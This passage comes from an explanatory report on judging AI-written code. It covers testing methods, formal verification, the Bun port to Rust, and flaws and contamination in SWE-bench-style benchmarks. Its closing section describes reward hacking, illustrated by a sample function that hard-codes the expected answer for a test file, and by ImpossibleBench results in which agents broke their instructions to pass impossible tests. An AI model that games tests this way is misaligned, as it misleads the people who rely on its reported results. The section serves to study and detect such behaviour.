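    (REPORTS / "t.txt").write_text(text)
    assert report_lines("t.txt") == lines
```

The test writes some lines to a file, with or without a final line break, and checks that the code reads back the same lines. Version 3 fails almost immediately. When Hypothesis finds a failure, it looks for a simpler one, and here it would probably report a file containing only the letter "a" with no line break after it.

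The tester never had to work out the answer for any particular file, but still had to choose the inputs and the rules. The generated lines contain only the letters a, b and c. If they could contain a form feed, Version 4 would fail as well, and the tester would have to decide what counts as a line. A careless rule can also accept wrong code. For example, a sorting function that always returns an empty list satisfies the rule "the output is in order", so the tester also needs a rule that the output contains the same items as the input.

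Fuzzing checks only that a program doesn't crash or hang, but it does so on huge numbers of random or slightly corrupted inputs. Coverage-guided fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and alter it further, which helps them get deeper into the program. Fuzzing misses wrong answers that don't cause a crash or hang.

Differential testing runs two implementations on the same inputs and uses one's outputs as the expected results for the other. If the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong or the specification doesn't say which result is right. EvalPlus works this way, and researchers have used the same method to compare AI-written patches with human ones on SWE-bench. Agreement is weaker evidence because both programs can make the same mistake. This is especially likely if the same model wrote both, since it may misread an ambiguous request the same way twice.

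### When a working program already exists

When the task is to translate or rebuild an existing program, the old program serves as a complete test oracle because running it gives the expected result for any input. Running it also settles questions such as what counts as a line. However, the old program's bugs become part of the specification.

The best-documented case is Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the language Zig to Rust in May 2026. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, and up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once for 11 days. Sumner has an interest in the story because he works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, but he gives unusually specific numbers.

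The Bun team had written their tests in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so the same tests worked on the old version and the new one. On one Linux system, the suite contains 60,624 tests with 1,386,826 checks. Sumner merged the new code when the whole suite passed on all six platforms. He says that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and that he checked by hand that the tests were running.

After the merge, people found 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version and no longer did. All have since been fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` evaluates its argument in every build, while Rust removes a `debug_assert!` and everything inside it from the release build that users get. The translation had put a necessary function call inside a `debug_assert!`, so a feature that refreshes a web page after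 an edit worked in debug builds but sometimes broke in release builds. Another mistake lowered the number of long file names Bun could track from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects reached that limit, but a test project would be unlikely to.

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), who created Zig, objects to relying on the test suite. The Zig version passed the same suite and was still full of bugs, so he asks why passing it should be enough for a million lines of new code that nobody has reviewed.

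He is right that the suite can't show that the new code is free of bugs. But the port only had to behave like the old version, and a suite of 1.4 million checks is strong evidence of that, though it has known gaps. At least two other copies of Claude also reviewed each piece of code with instructions to find faults, and Sumner read much of it himself. Many of the old bugs were memory errors, which Rust's compiler rejects outside blocks marked `unsafe`. About 4% of the new code is in such blocks. After the merge, the team ran fuzzers on every parser in Bun, and 100 billion runs led to around 15 proposed fixes.

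Outside checks help because the people who wrote a program also decided what to test. Prisma, a database company, ran one script on both the Zig and Rust versions of Bun to reproduce a memory leak. Memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 rounds on the stable Zig release, but peaked at roughly 118 MiB in a run of 4,096 rounds on the Rust version. Bun also runs tests from Node.js, the older program it is meant to replace. It publishes the results for each module, which are more useful than an overall percentage to someone who needs a particular module. In version 1.4, the first release in Rust, Bun passes 349 of Node's 358 tests for handling files, but only 22 of 110 for its debugging interface.

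*MirrorCode*, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI and METR, which evaluates AI models, uses the same idea. An agent must rebuild one of 25 existing programs without access to its source code or the internet. It can run the original any number of times, and it gets the documentation and some example tests. To succeed, its version must print exactly the same text as the original on every test. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden, so an agent can't pass by storing the answers to the ones it has seen. The graders also copy its code to a separate machine that doesn't contain the original, so it can't simply call the old program.

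Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate in June 2026, at 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). GPT-5.5 followed with 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The MirrorCode paper, quoted in Clark's *Import AI 466* (2026), reports that agents rebuilt 17 of the 25 programs perfectly at least once. The hardest program was ruff, which checks and formats Python code.

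Failed attempts typically still passed 90% or more of the tests. In the best-known example, Claude Opus 4.7 spent 14 hours and $251 rebuilding gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines that Epoch AI thinks would take an unaided engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed all but one of 2,001 tests, failing only on a rarely used command for editing dates. That counts as a failure under the strict rule, although Epoch AI calls the program near-perfect.

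Requiring every test to pass makes a score very sensitive to the size of the suite. A program with an independent 99.9% chance of passing each of 2,000 tests would pass them all only 14% of the time. Real failures cluster, so the effect is smaller in practice, but it still helps to look at both the share of programs that pass every test and the share of tests passed.

*ProgramBench*, published a month earlier, also asks agents to rebuild programs, but no model fully succeeded on any of its 200 tasks. Opus 4.7 again did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. The difference between 56% and zero comes from the set-up. *ProgramBench* includes very large programs such as the video tool FFmpeg, gives the agent no example tests, and stops each run after six hours. Its Opus 4.7 runs cost $3.81 on average, compared with $251 for gotree, so neither success rate means much without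 its budget.

Both benchmarks use open-source programs, which the models have probably seen in training. Epoch AI screened for memorised code and found that agents rebuilt some programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on some that did, but it can't rule out that memorisation helped. MirrorCode also grades only what the program prints, not how easy the code is to change.

### Proving code correct

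A machine-checked proof covers every input, whereas all the methods so far run the program on only some inputs. Someone writes the specification as a logical statement, and a program called a verifier checks that the code satisfies it. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus adds one to Rust. In the Lean language, which mathematicians also use, the author writes out a proof and a small, trusted program checks each step.

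Here is a Dafny method that returns the largest number in a list.

```dafny
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures r in nums
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |nums| ==> nums[i] <= r
{
  r := nums[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < |nums|
    invariant 1 <= k <= |nums|
    invariant r in nums
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> nums[i] <= r
  {
    if nums[k] > r { r := nums[k]; }
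    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, which callers must meet by passing a non-empty list. The `ensures` lines are postconditions, which the code must guarantee. The result must be in the list, and no number in the list can be larger.

The verifier can't try every list, so it reasons about the loop using the `invariant` lines, which state what must be true each time the program reaches the top of the loop. The last invariant is that `r` is at least as large as each of the first `k` numbers. Dafny checks that the invariants hold when the loop begins and that each pass preserves them. When the loop ends, `k` equals the length of the list, so the last invariant implies the second postcondition. Dafny also checks that the loop ends and that the code never reads past the end of the list.

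Like a strict type checker, Dafny rejects some correct code, such as a method that is missing an invariant. Writing the missing hints used to take experts a long time, but language models have begun to do it.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof. The share of tasks that at least one model solved was 82.2% in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean. Proofs in Verus must deal with details such as numbers too large for fixed-size integers, which Dafny's mathematical integers avoid. The paper attributes the low Lean result to models having trained mostly on mathematical theorems, with little practice at proving programs. GPT-5, the best single model on Verus and Lean, solved 30.9% and 17.9% of the tasks respectively, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

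Later systems do better, at least in Dafny. *AxDafny* (2026), an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, verified 92.7% of the 782 programs in DafnyBench, where the code already exists and the system supplies the missing hints. On a harder set of programming-contest problems, it verified 52 of the 100 medium-difficulty tasks. The researchers then translated those 52 programs into Python and ran the contest's tests. Only 6 passed, while 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory. None returned a wrong answer, so the proofs may all have been sound, but the specifications didn't cover speed.

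A specification can also fail to describe what was asked. Suppose the only postcondition of `Max` were `ensures r >= 0`. Dafny would verify a method that always returns 0, even though the correct answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. The postcondition also rules out the correct answer for the list −3, −1, which is −1. If `Max` had no postcondition, Dafny would check only that the code ends and doesn't crash.

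A verifier can accept code without establishing that it does what was asked. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced a published pipeline in which a model writes Dafny code, the verifier checks it, and a tool translates it into Python. With Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the samples. Of the accepted samples, 94.7% had no postcondition, so verification established almost nothing about what the function returns. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a definition in the separate specification. The other 3.4% stated a postcondition directly in the method. Some of these may be good, because the researchers checked only for the reference and didn't judge what the postconditions meant.

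Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own system, which rejects any component whose postconditions don't refer to the specification. It wrote Rust programs for two sets of problems. Hidden tests failed 11.5% of the 1,080 fully verified samples from the first set and 14.8% of the 1,545 from the second. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from faulty tests, and the paper doesn't separate the causes, but a weak specification seems the most likely one.

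They checked the specifications directly on the second set. Post2Exe, a check from an earlier benchmark called VeriContest, turns a postcondition into a small program and runs it on answers known to be right or wrong. The program should accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones. For example, the postcondition `r >= 0` fails the check because it accepts the wrong answer 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. Of 1,316 solutions that had a proof and passed the hidden tests, only 535 (40.7%) had a specification that passed both this check and a similar one for the precondition. So most of these solutions passed the tests, but their proofs were of something other than what the problem asked for.

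Anyone who reads that AI-written code is "verified" should start with the postconditions, which are usually much shorter than the code, and check whether they rule out a few wrong answers. Searching the files for Dafny's `{:axiom}` and `{:verify false}` markers also helps, because they make the verifier accept a statement without proof or skip a piece of code. A method with either marker can pass without having been proved.

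## Reading scores on repository benchmarks

In a repository benchmark, an agent has to fix a fault or add a feature in an existing project, and tests check the result. The score is the share of tasks on which every test passed. Many published claims about AI and code are based on such scores, and what a score means depends on where the tests came from.

### How a SWE-bench task works

SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 tasks based on finished GitHub work in 12 open-source Python projects.

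1. The benchmark's builders find an issue, which is a report of a bug or a request for a change, that the project resolved with a pull request.
2. They split the pull request in two. The changes to the program become the reference solution, also called the gold patch. The changes to the tests become the hidden tests.
3. They take the repository back to its state just before the pull request.
4. They run the tests with and without the reference solution. Fail-to-pass tests fail without it and pass with it, so they show whether a patch resolves the issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass both times, so they show whether a patch breaks something else.
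5. The agent receives the issue text and the old repository, but not the hidden tests, and returns a patch.
6. The grader adds the patch and the hidden tests to the old repository and runs the test files that the pull request changed. The task counts as solved only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes.

Suppose a project ships Version 3 of `report_lines`, and a user opens an issue saying that some reports lose their last line. The maintainer switches to `splitlines` and adds a test with a file that has no final line break. The new test is fail-to-pass, and the old test with `may.txt` is pass-to-pass. An agent that deleted `[:-1]` would pass the new test but fail the old one, because `may.txt` would now produce an extra empty line. An agent that wrote Version 4 would pass both, even though it lets visitors read files outside the folder.

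A task grades fairly if every correct patch passes its tests and every wrong patch fails them. But maintainers wrote the original tests to check one particular fix, for colleagues who could read that fix. OpenAI therefore worked with the SWE-bench team in 2024 on a cleaner subset, SWE-bench Verified. Experienced engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept 500 that seemed to have clear descriptions and fair tests.

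### Wrong patches that pass

The grader in step 6 runs only some of the project's tests. To measure what it misses, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, took all 877 patches that SWE-bench Verified had accepted from three agent systems. The systems were CodeStory, which scored 62.2%, Learn-by-interact (60.2%) and OpenHands (53.0%).

The researchers first ran all of each project's tests, except those that only check coding style or that fail at random. On average, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed a test that the reference solution passed. For example, CodeStory's patch changed how the web framework Django encodes session data. It passed the graded test files but failed a test in another file because Django's existing decoder could not read the result. Running the full suite lowered the three scores by an average of 4.5 points.

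Some wrong patches pass the full suite too. To find them, Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, which uses differential testing to compare an accepted patch with its reference solution.

1. PatchDiff skips any patch that is identical to the reference solution apart from comments.
2. It runs the developers' tests and records which functions call which, to find functions that a test calls directly and that lead to the changed code. It keeps at most ten, preferring those closest to the change.
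3. For each of these functions, it shows a language model both patches and the relevant code. It asks for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other.
4. If a test fails with both patches, the model gets up to two chances to repair it.
5. PatchDiff runs each remaining test 20 times with each patch. It keeps a test only if it passes all 20 times with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

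One issue concerned SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. In a certain mode, creating a point with ordinary coordinates raised the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted". The reference solution corrected the check for imaginary numbers. CodeStory's patch switched the check off in that mode, which also removed the error. PatchDiff generated a test that creates a point with an imaginary coordinate. The reference solution correctly raises the error, while CodeStory's patch creates an invalid point.

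PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the accepted patches. A difference isn't always a mistake, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issues didn't specify the intended behaviour. They estimated that 11.0% of accepted patches are wrong by scaling up the 22 and adding the patches that only the full test suite had caught.

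The paper gives two figures for how much this inflates the scores, 6.2 points in the abstract and 6.4 in the body. The 6.4 figure fits the data better. The three scores average 58.5%, and 11.0% of that is 6.4 points. Recomputing from the counts gives about 97 wrong patches in 1,500 attempts, or 6.5 points.

The 11.0% leaves out every undecided patch. If all of those were also wrong, the share would be about 31%. PatchDiff also used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to write its tests, so it probably missed some differences.

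### Correct patches that fail

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI examined whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. It audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged.

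They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and insisted on details of the reference solution that a correct patch didn't need to share.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for behaviour that the task description never mentioned.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 did not pass them consistently. It comes to 82 tasks, or about 16% of all 500. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which marks the benchmark as "Flawed", had earlier put the error rate at 5–10%. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. o3 passed them consistently, so their tests are possible to pass, but they may be too weak to reject wrong solutions. Finding these false passes requires an audit of successes, like the one by Wang and colleagues.

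Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, provides an example of a narrow test. The issue was a request for Pylint's diagrams to show the types that programmers write in their code. The reference solution happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by that name. A patch that draws the diagrams correctly but lacks a function with that name fails before any test runs.

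One example of a wide test comes from SymPy. A pull request fixed three separate issues with the function `nthroot_mod`. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often made the described fix and then failed the tests for the other two.

### Answers in the training data

By September 2026 the leading system had reached the 97.00% that Kadam reports, although scores should have stayed near 84% if 82 tasks were nearly impossible to pass honestly. The system failed 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of those 82, assuming the tasks had not changed. A strong model can infer some hidden requirements from a project's conventions, and it may also have memorized the answer.

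Contamination means that benchmark tasks or their answers were in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid in repository benchmarks because the repositories, issues and fixes are all public. OpenAI noticed it when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors had thought almost impossible. One of these required a new option called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added `edit_only` around version 4.1. A model that hadn't memorized this detail could follow the description correctly and still fail the test.

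To test for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had each task's number, description, reference solution and tests. It had 15 turns to draw out details and could change its approach after each answer. A judge model rated how much information in the answers had not been in the prompts. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer.

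All three models could reproduce some reference solutions or exact details of some task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash Preview did so for a Django task when given only the task's number, including the new pattern for valid usernames. This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not say how many or estimate how many points this added to their scores.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring that by disguising the repositories. Its system rewords the issue, renames files, functions and classes, reorders the code within files, and rewrites the code near the fault without changing its behaviour. A Django class called `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The system translates the agent's commands back to the real names, so the underlying task and its tests stay the same.

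Disguising the tasks in SWE-bench Verified lowered the scores of four models by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which the researchers tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, fell the most. GPT-5.4-mini fell from 46.8% to 35.6% on the full set. Renaming caused most of the drop, while rewording the issue made almost no difference. On one Django task, the disguise increased the number of actions the agent needed to produce the same patch from 37 to 217.

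The disguise might simply make any repository harder to understand. To check, the researchers ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks from after the model's release, and it solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports the memory explanation only weakly, because a drop in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have meant solving only four or five fewer tasks.

Memorized solutions don't account for all of the lost points. A programmer who knows Django well would also slow down if someone renamed everything in it. The distinction between memorized solutions and familiar names matters little to a company with private code, because the model will have seen neither in training.

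### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI's February post recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI launched in September 2025. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 repositories in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. The reference solutions often span several files. People wrote the task descriptions and included lists of requirements to avoid the hidden-name problem. OpenAI's contamination test found fewer and milder cases, and no model could reproduce a complete reference solution verbatim.

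OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after five months, when an audit found many of the tasks broken. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI examined the benchmark in the same spirit as before. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published by OpenAI in July 2026, describes the audit. An automated filter checked the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspect tasks. Two groups reviewed the flagged tasks independently. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Software engineers, five to a task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%.

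In one broken task, the description specified the exact text for a line in a table of contents and gave examples that begin with one space. The hidden tests required two spaces, so a model that followed the description failed.

A system can pass a task that has been judged broken. One that scores 80.3% fails 144 tasks, so it must have passed more than 50 of the 200 that the agents judged broken. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

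In October, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) published a repaired version of the benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They and their contractors changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, leaving 642. The table groups the 480 by main defect and shows how each defect distorts a score.

| Defect | Repaired | Removed | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests require something the description never states | 119 | 22 | Too low |
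| The description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | Too low |
| The grading program or test environment is faulty | 228 | 19 | Mostly too low |
| The description gives away part of the solution | 18 | 4 | Too high |
| The tests leave part of the change unchecked | 1 | 33 | Too high |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Varies |

The total of 480 is 66% of the benchmark, but grades were wrong less often than that. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to grading files, such as a script that ran a project's whole test suite when a few tests were enough.

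After one engineer repaired a task description, a second, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote a patch from the new text alone. The edit was accepted only if that patch passed the hidden tests. This unusually good check catches tests that reject correct code, but it can't catch tests that accept wrong code, so scores on the repaired version of the benchmark may still include false passes.

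Dan and colleagues also cut off internet access. On the original version, one leading model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 account for almost 16 percentage points of its score on the 731-task benchmark. Blocking the network doesn't address training on the answers, and the fixes in this benchmark are older than the models tested, so the models could have trained on them.

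After the repairs, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks. The rise from 80.3% in the spring is due partly to stronger models and partly to the repairs. A sample of 27 tasks with repaired descriptions included 18 that every tested system had failed before the repair. All the leading systems solved 15 of those 18 afterwards, so flaws in the benchmark probably caused many of the remaining failures on the old version.

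### Correcting a score for grading errors

False passes push a score up and false fails push it down, so the net error can be in either direction. Let s be the published score and t the share of tasks that the system truly solved. Let a be the false-fail rate, the share of correct solutions that the tests reject. Let b be the false-pass rate, the share of wrong solutions that the tests accept. The published score then has two parts:

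s = t(1 − a) + (1 − t)b

The first part is the correct solutions that pass, and the second is the wrong solutions that pass. Solving for t gives the correction:

t = (s − b) / (1 − a − b)

If the score is 0.80, with a = 0.05 and b = 0.20, the formula gives t = 0.60/0.75 = 0.80. Out of 100 tasks, the system solved 80 and failed 20. The tests wrongly rejected 4 of the solved tasks and wrongly accepted 4 of the failed ones, so the errors cancel. If b is 0.40 instead, t = 0.40/0.55, or about 0.73, so the score overstates the system's true success rate by about seven points.

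Finding a and b is difficult. The 11.0% from Wang and colleagues is the share of *accepted* patches that are wrong, while b is the share of *wrong* patches that the tests accept. Wrong patches made up 6.4 points of their average score of 58.5%. If there were no false fails, 52.1% of tasks were truly solved and 47.9% were not. The tests accepted wrong patches for 6.4 of those 47.9 points, so b was about 0.13.

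The two rates imply very different true scores when the reported score is high. If b is still 0.13 for a system that scores 97%, its true score is about 96.5%, because it produces few wrong patches for the tests to miss. If 11.0% of its accepted patches are still wrong, its true score is about 86%. The second case is plausible because a strong model's mistakes are more likely to be near misses, which are the hardest for tests to catch, so b probably rises as models improve. Only a new audit of that system's own patches could show which figure is closer to its true score.

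Error rates measured on one group of systems can give impossible scores for another. Datacurve, a company that publishes the rival benchmark DeepSWE, audited SWE-Bench Pro in May 2026. It ran ten model configurations three times on each of 30 tasks and asked a language model to judge the patches. According to VentureBeat, the benchmark accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. With these rates as b and a, a score of 80.3% corresponds to a true score of 106%.

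Perhaps the percentages are shares of all runs, in which case the corrected score is 80.3 − 8.5 + 24 = 95.8%. Or perhaps the weaker models in the audit had more false fails than the strongest model would. Either way, anyone who quotes an error rate should say what it is a percentage of. Datacurve also has an obvious commercial interest in its audit, and 30 tasks is a small sample.

Better estimates come from running code. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks for training agents, and accepted no verdict based on judgement alone. When a model flagged a possible false fail, an agent had to write a patch that followed the description but differed from the reference solution in the disputed detail, and the tests had to reject it. Confirming a false pass required a specific patch and an input that showed it was wrong. Repairing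 the tasks was harder than finding the faults, and only 184 of 588 attempted repairs succeeded.

To estimate both rates for one system, an evaluator can draw a random sample of its patches, including both passes and failures, and check each one by some means other than the benchmark's tests. The evaluator then estimates a from the correct patches and b from the wrong ones. A system with very few wrong patches gives a poor estimate of b, however large the sample of tasks.

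### Harness, effort and luck

A score measures the whole system, including the harness, not just the model. SWE-bench's main leaderboard mixes simple loops with systems that make several attempts and review them, so comparing two entries can be like comparing a pass@1 score with a best-of-k score. The site has a separate "bash only" ranking for comparing models, which runs every model in the same minimal harness. Willison points out that this is fair to the models but doesn't measure the quality of the harnesses people actually use.

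A model's score can depend heavily on the test setup. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits at the same time, and the models it re-ran performed significantly better. Older and newer results are therefore not directly comparable, and Epoch AI's default view leaves out the older ones.

Dan and colleagues isolated the effect of the harness by running three open-weight models on all 642 tasks in each of three harnesses, mini-swe-agent, Pi and OpenCode. The gap between a model's best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest of the three. The two stronger models solved about 96% of the tasks, which left little room for a harness to help, so the effect may be larger on harder tasks. Token use varied more than scores did. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent.

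Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. It makes comparisons harder because companies name their settings differently and the tests usually have limits. The main results from Dan and colleagues use one setting per model, ranging from "high" to "max", so they can't show the effect of effort alone. They do show how effort can run into a time limit. Each task had a 50-minute limit, which 78 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's runs reached. The patch was already good enough in 65 of those runs, but the other 13 account for over a third of the model's failures.

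Scores on the same benchmark may even cover different tasks. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because the other 16 don't run reliably on its machines. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that its exclusions have a negligible effect, but in the worst case they could change a score by 3.2 percentage points.

Chance accounts for some of the remaining difference in scores. With one attempt per task, the pass rates in the three-harness experiment had standard errors of 0.6 to 1.4 points, so a one-point lead is weak evidence of a real difference. The top two models in the main results, Claude Opus 5 (99.4%) and Claude Fable 5.1 (99.1%), are two tasks apart.

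Evaluators can guard against hidden differences by first reproducing a known result. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it reran GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's harness and reproduced OpenAI's reported score before publishing its own comparison. CAIS also published details of its hardware.

### Rankings and trends

A flawed benchmark can still rank systems correctly. If a and b are the same for every system, the correction formula changes the scores but not their order. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) reports that, at the benchmark's launch, the same four models led as on SWE-bench Verified, although the tasks were different and the scores were much lower.

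Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, tested rankings more directly on SWE-Milestone, a benchmark built from chains of dependent tasks. In 25 of its 98 graded stages, a test depends on a name or file path that the description doesn't state and an agent couldn't infer. Parts of the project with such a test failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. The affected tests shifted scores within individual repositories and favoured agents that reproduce the original names, but removing them left the overall ranking largely unchanged.

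The gap between two systems' scores is less reliable than their order. In the study by Wang and colleagues, Learn-by-interact led OpenHands by 7.2 points, but by only 2.2 points without the patches that behaved differently from the reference solution. Close rankings can reverse if the systems have different error rates. If 5% of each system's correct patches fail the tests (a = 0.05), a system that scores 80% and has 40% of its wrong patches pass (b = 0.40) has truly solved about 73% of the tasks. One that scores 78% and has 20% of its wrong patches pass (b = 0.20) has solved about 77%.

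Trends are informative while scores are in the middle of the scale. Grading errors that stay about the same can't produce a rise from 23.3% to 80.3%, though memorised fixes and open internet access can account for part of such a rise. Near the top, a trend reflects the benchmark more than the model's ability, because unfair tasks make up a growing share of the remaining failures and further gains may come from better guesses at hidden requirements.

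Harder tasks can restore some of the differences between models. Dan and colleagues selected 51 tasks that at least two of five model families had failed. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash tie on the other 591 tasks, but on these 51, Astra solves 46 and Gemini 30. Selecting tasks by failure makes the tested models look worse than they would on a new set of equally hard tasks, so the gap between their scores is more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

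### Where the benchmarks stand in late 2026

The table lists a leading score and its date for each benchmark. The June SWE-Bench Pro score is for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and comes from a comparison by R&D World (2026).

| Benchmark | Tasks | Leading score | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 97.0% (September) | OpenAI stopped reporting it in February |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public part | 731 | 80.3% (June) | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July |
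| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 642 | 99.4% (October) | Repaired, but close to its ceiling |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, hard tasks | 51 | 98.0% (October) | Separates weaker systems, but not the top four |

These benchmarks can still identify a weak system, but a high score no longer distinguishes the best systems from one another. On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, the smaller and cheaper systems scored from 87.2% to 97.5% overall, and from 52.9% to 88.2% on the hard tasks.

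Companies still quote the old scores, sometimes with warnings. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5.5 has an asterisk about "evidence of memorization" next to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score. Anthropic's footnotes for Claude Opus 4.7 also mention memorised problems. He argues that no one should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail showing what reviewers checked, which hidden details the tests require and how the score changes on a cleaner subset. OpenAI published its findings about both benchmarks but not its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't calculate the score on a cleaner subset.

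Ganhotra also objects to companies' private benchmarks. OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal test called Expert-SWE, against 68.5% for its previous model. It did not report results for competitors or explain how it built or checked the tasks. A private test is less likely to be contaminated, but nobody outside the company can estimate a or b for it.

Newer benchmarks are designed to avoid these faults. DeepSWE has 113 tasks in five languages, which Datacurve wrote from scratch and never submitted to the original projects. According to Epoch AI, its hand-written graders check what a program does, not how it is written. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve's audit found false passes 0.3% of the time and false fails 1.1% of the time, but Datacurve was checking its own benchmark. FrontierCode grades whether a maintainer would accept the change, which passing tests can't establish.

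Almost all of these scores also come from single tasks that start from a sound repository. Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the agent's earlier work. The agents completed 95% of the requests on average when given them separately, but 51% when given them in a chain. The main cause of the drop was mistakes that the agents' own tests had missed and later requests built on.

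## Detecting code written only to pass the tests

The mistakes that Gupta's agents built on were honest ones that weak tests had let through. An agent can also pass a test without attempting the task. This function passes the test that came with Version 3 of `report_lines`:

```python
def report_lines(name):
    if name == "may.txt":
        return ["alpha", "beta"]
    return []
```

A function that should read a file might instead look for the name used in the test and return the expected answer. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means passing the grader's checks without doing the task. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method that gives a model a numerical reward for good results. In code, common forms are returning the expected outputs for known inputs and changing the tests. Researchers also call it cheating, which here describes what the code does and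 implies nothing about the model's intent.

Version 3 is an honest mistake because it was written to handle every file. But both functions would fail a test on a file with no final line break, so someone has to read the code to tell them apart. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) counted code as cheating if it named specific test inputs, broke the rules by adjusting a value to satisfy a test, or changed the test file. A general formula that happened to fit the visible tests counted as honest.

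### ImpossibleBench

Cheats and real solutions both pass an ordinary benchmark's tests, so the score can't separate them. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made real solutions impossible. They took 103 programming-contest problems and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the task description. Each task has two versions:

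- In the "one-off" version, one expected value is wrong. The test for `report_lines` might expect "alpha" and "gamma" from a file that contains "alpha" and "beta".
- In the "conflicting" version, the original check stays and a second check demands a different result for the same input.

The agents could read and edit the tests and resubmit after a failure. The standard prompt told them to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not to shape their code to pass it, so a pass means the agent broke its instructions. The table shows how GPT-5's cheating rate, the share of impossible tasks it passed, varied with the task and the prompt.

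| Tasks | Tests | Prompt | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | One-off | Standard | 76% |
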